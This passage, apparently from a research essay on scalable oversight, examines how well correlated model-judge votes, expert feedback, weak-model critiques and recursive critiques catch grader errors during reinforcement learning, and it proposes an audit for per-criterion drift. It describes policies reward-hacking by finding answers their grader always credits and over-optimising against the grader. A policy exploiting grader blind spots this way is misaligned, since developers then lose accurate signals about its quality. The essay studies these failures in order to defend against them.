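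Voting helps much less when the copies fail together. If a fifth of each copy's failures affect all three copies at once, at least one of the ten decisions fails about 2.2% of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring this below about 2%. Voting can even increase errors if each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, because a majority of three independent copies then gets it wrong about 65% of the time.

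Voting also works best when there is one right answer. Christiano pointed out that if a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, copies that each pick a different good answer may have no way to outvote the bad one. A yes-or-no verdict on one criterion avoids this problem, so voting suits fine-grained grading better than open-ended work.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), repeated votes on each step of a 20-disk puzzle produced more than a million correct steps in a row. A few steps needed notably more votes than the rest, which may mean that the model tended to repeat the same mistake there. A program could confirm the correct move at each step, so the result doesn't carry over directly to grading relevance.

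Votes on less clear-cut questions are much less independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is approximately

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, when independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Its unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these questions also divide people, so not every "error" is a clear mistake. But Kohli found a similar loss of independence on two other datasets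 of this kind and in a test of choosing the better of two answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated that ten model judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The most accurate frontier models were even less independent of each other, including models from different companies. Copies of one model, or a model and its successor, probably share even more errors.

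Reinforcement learning has some protection against random errors, as Christiano noted. If an overseer fails at random 1% of the time, the average reward changes by only about 0.01, so the policy should still avoid very bad actions. With five equally weighted criteria, the same failure rate on one of them would change the average by only 0.002. However, this protection disappears if the policy finds a kind of answer on which the grader always fails, because the policy then gains that criterion's full 0.2 every time.

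### Expert feedback in small amounts

Voting among similar models can't replace an outside reference, but a developer may not need much outside judgement. Ye and Benton tested this by training a policy on its grader's scores until the expert's scores began to fall, then collecting new written feedback from the expert, updating the grader and continuing the training. Besides the short stories, they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

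They compared the untrained policy's score with that of a policy trained directly on the expert's grades, the costly method they wanted to avoid. They measured success as the share of the gap between these two scores that their training method recovered.

| Method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback used to rewrite the grading prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
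| Expert feedback used to retrain the grader | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Retraining the grader worked much better than changing its instructions. The expert's written comments also mattered. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores stopped being useful within 200 training steps of each update, even with as much data as the most expensive version. In a comparison with less data, graders trained on the comments without the scores did as well as graders trained on both.

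Written comments can mention faults that the listed criteria don't cover, so they are a promising way to prevent some qualities from being sacrificed for others. But the expert gave only one overall score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the updates kept the evaluation accurate on each separate criterion. The expert was also a model, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice.

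### Critiques from weaker models

An outside reference might not need to be as capable as the policy. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker one criticise the answer and the strong model revise it. With Phi-4-14B as the strong model and a version about a quarter of its size as the critic, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on graduate-level science questions and from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test.

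The critiques may not account for all of the improvement, because the comparison did not include revision without a critique. On the instruction-following test, the researchers also deliberately chose critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed. Accuracy still rose to 68.3%, so much of the gain may come from making a second attempt.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model on what it learned from useful critiques, and report that it improved over several rounds. They kept a critique from the weak critic only if it was relevant and the revised answer matched an answer key. A developer using this method for relevance or completeness would need some other way to decide which revisions are better.

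### Critiques of critiques

Checking a critique may be easier than writing one, since the critique has already picked out the important steps. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 people and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. People who answered school mathematics questions alone were right 66.3% of the time. Accuracy was 82.5% for people who saw two answers and critiqued them, 90.6% for people who reviewed two such critiques, and 93.8% for people at the next level up.

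Part of the gain comes from combining more people's work. A majority vote among independent answers, using as much total effort as the highest level, was right 85.9% of the time, so the critiques still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

The results were less consistent when people judged a model's work on harder questions. On one mathematics test, people alone scored 43.8% and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 63.3%. People who judged the model's answers scored 68.8%, and people who judged its critiques scored 70.3%. Adding another level of critique lowered the score to 65.6%. Each question was worth about 1.6 points, so the last four scores differ by about one to four questions.

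Models did much worse at the top of such a chain. On difficult questions, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer in 55.5% of its critiques when one of the two answers was right, but in only 1.1% when both were wrong. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 42.3% and 13.6%. Further levels of critique did not help either model recover when everything it saw was wrong. These models are old, but the result shows why we can't rely on more levels of self-critique to remove shared errors.

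### An audit that can find drift in one criterion

None of these methods was designed to detect drift in a single criterion. Human experts can test for it by grading each criterion separately.

Before the first round, the experts grade a set of the starting policy's answers on every criterion, and the developer keeps these answers out of training. After each round, the experts grade a random sample of the latest policy's answers. They don't know which policy wrote an answer or what the automatic grader decided. Each batch also includes some answers they graded earlier, to show whether their standards have changed.

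The developer then runs the original grader and the latest grader on both sets of answers. For each criterion, the main figure is how often a grader credits an answer that the experts failed. Results for relevance might look like this:

| | Starting policy's answers | Latest policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 10% | 24% |
| Latest grader | 11% | 30% |

A developer who kept using the same test answers would see a change from 10% to 11% and miss the problem. The original grader's 24% on new answers means the policy has learned to write irrelevant answers that pass. The latest grader's 30% means retraining has made the grader more lenient towards such answers. The developer should also calculate how often each grader fails answers that the experts passed, because a grader can become harsher.

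The sample has to include answers that the grader credited, because only those can contain false credit. Detecting a rise in the false-credit rate from 10% to 20% with 80% probability takes about 200 failed answers from each policy. Testing five criteria gives five chances of a false alarm, so keeping the overall risk near 5% raises the number to about 300. If a quarter of answers fail a given criterion, experts need to grade about 1,200 answers per round on all five criteria. That is 6,000 verdicts, or 100 hours at one minute each. An audit of about 370 answers could detect a rise from 10% to 30%.

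Verdicts on listed criteria can't show that a criterion is missing or that a weight is unsuitable. The experts should therefore also compare answers from the starting and latest policies without seeing the rubric, and write down what they dislike. If the same unlisted fault keeps appearing, the developer can add a criterion for it. If the experts' choices no longer fit the current weights, the developer can estimate new ones from those choices.

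The developer should decide before training how large a change in the score on any one criterion will stop the loop, even if the total score has risen. Ye and Benton found it difficult to reverse the damage once a policy had over-optimised against its grader. When an audit fails, returning to the last policy and grader that passed is therefore safer than continuing to train the new ones.
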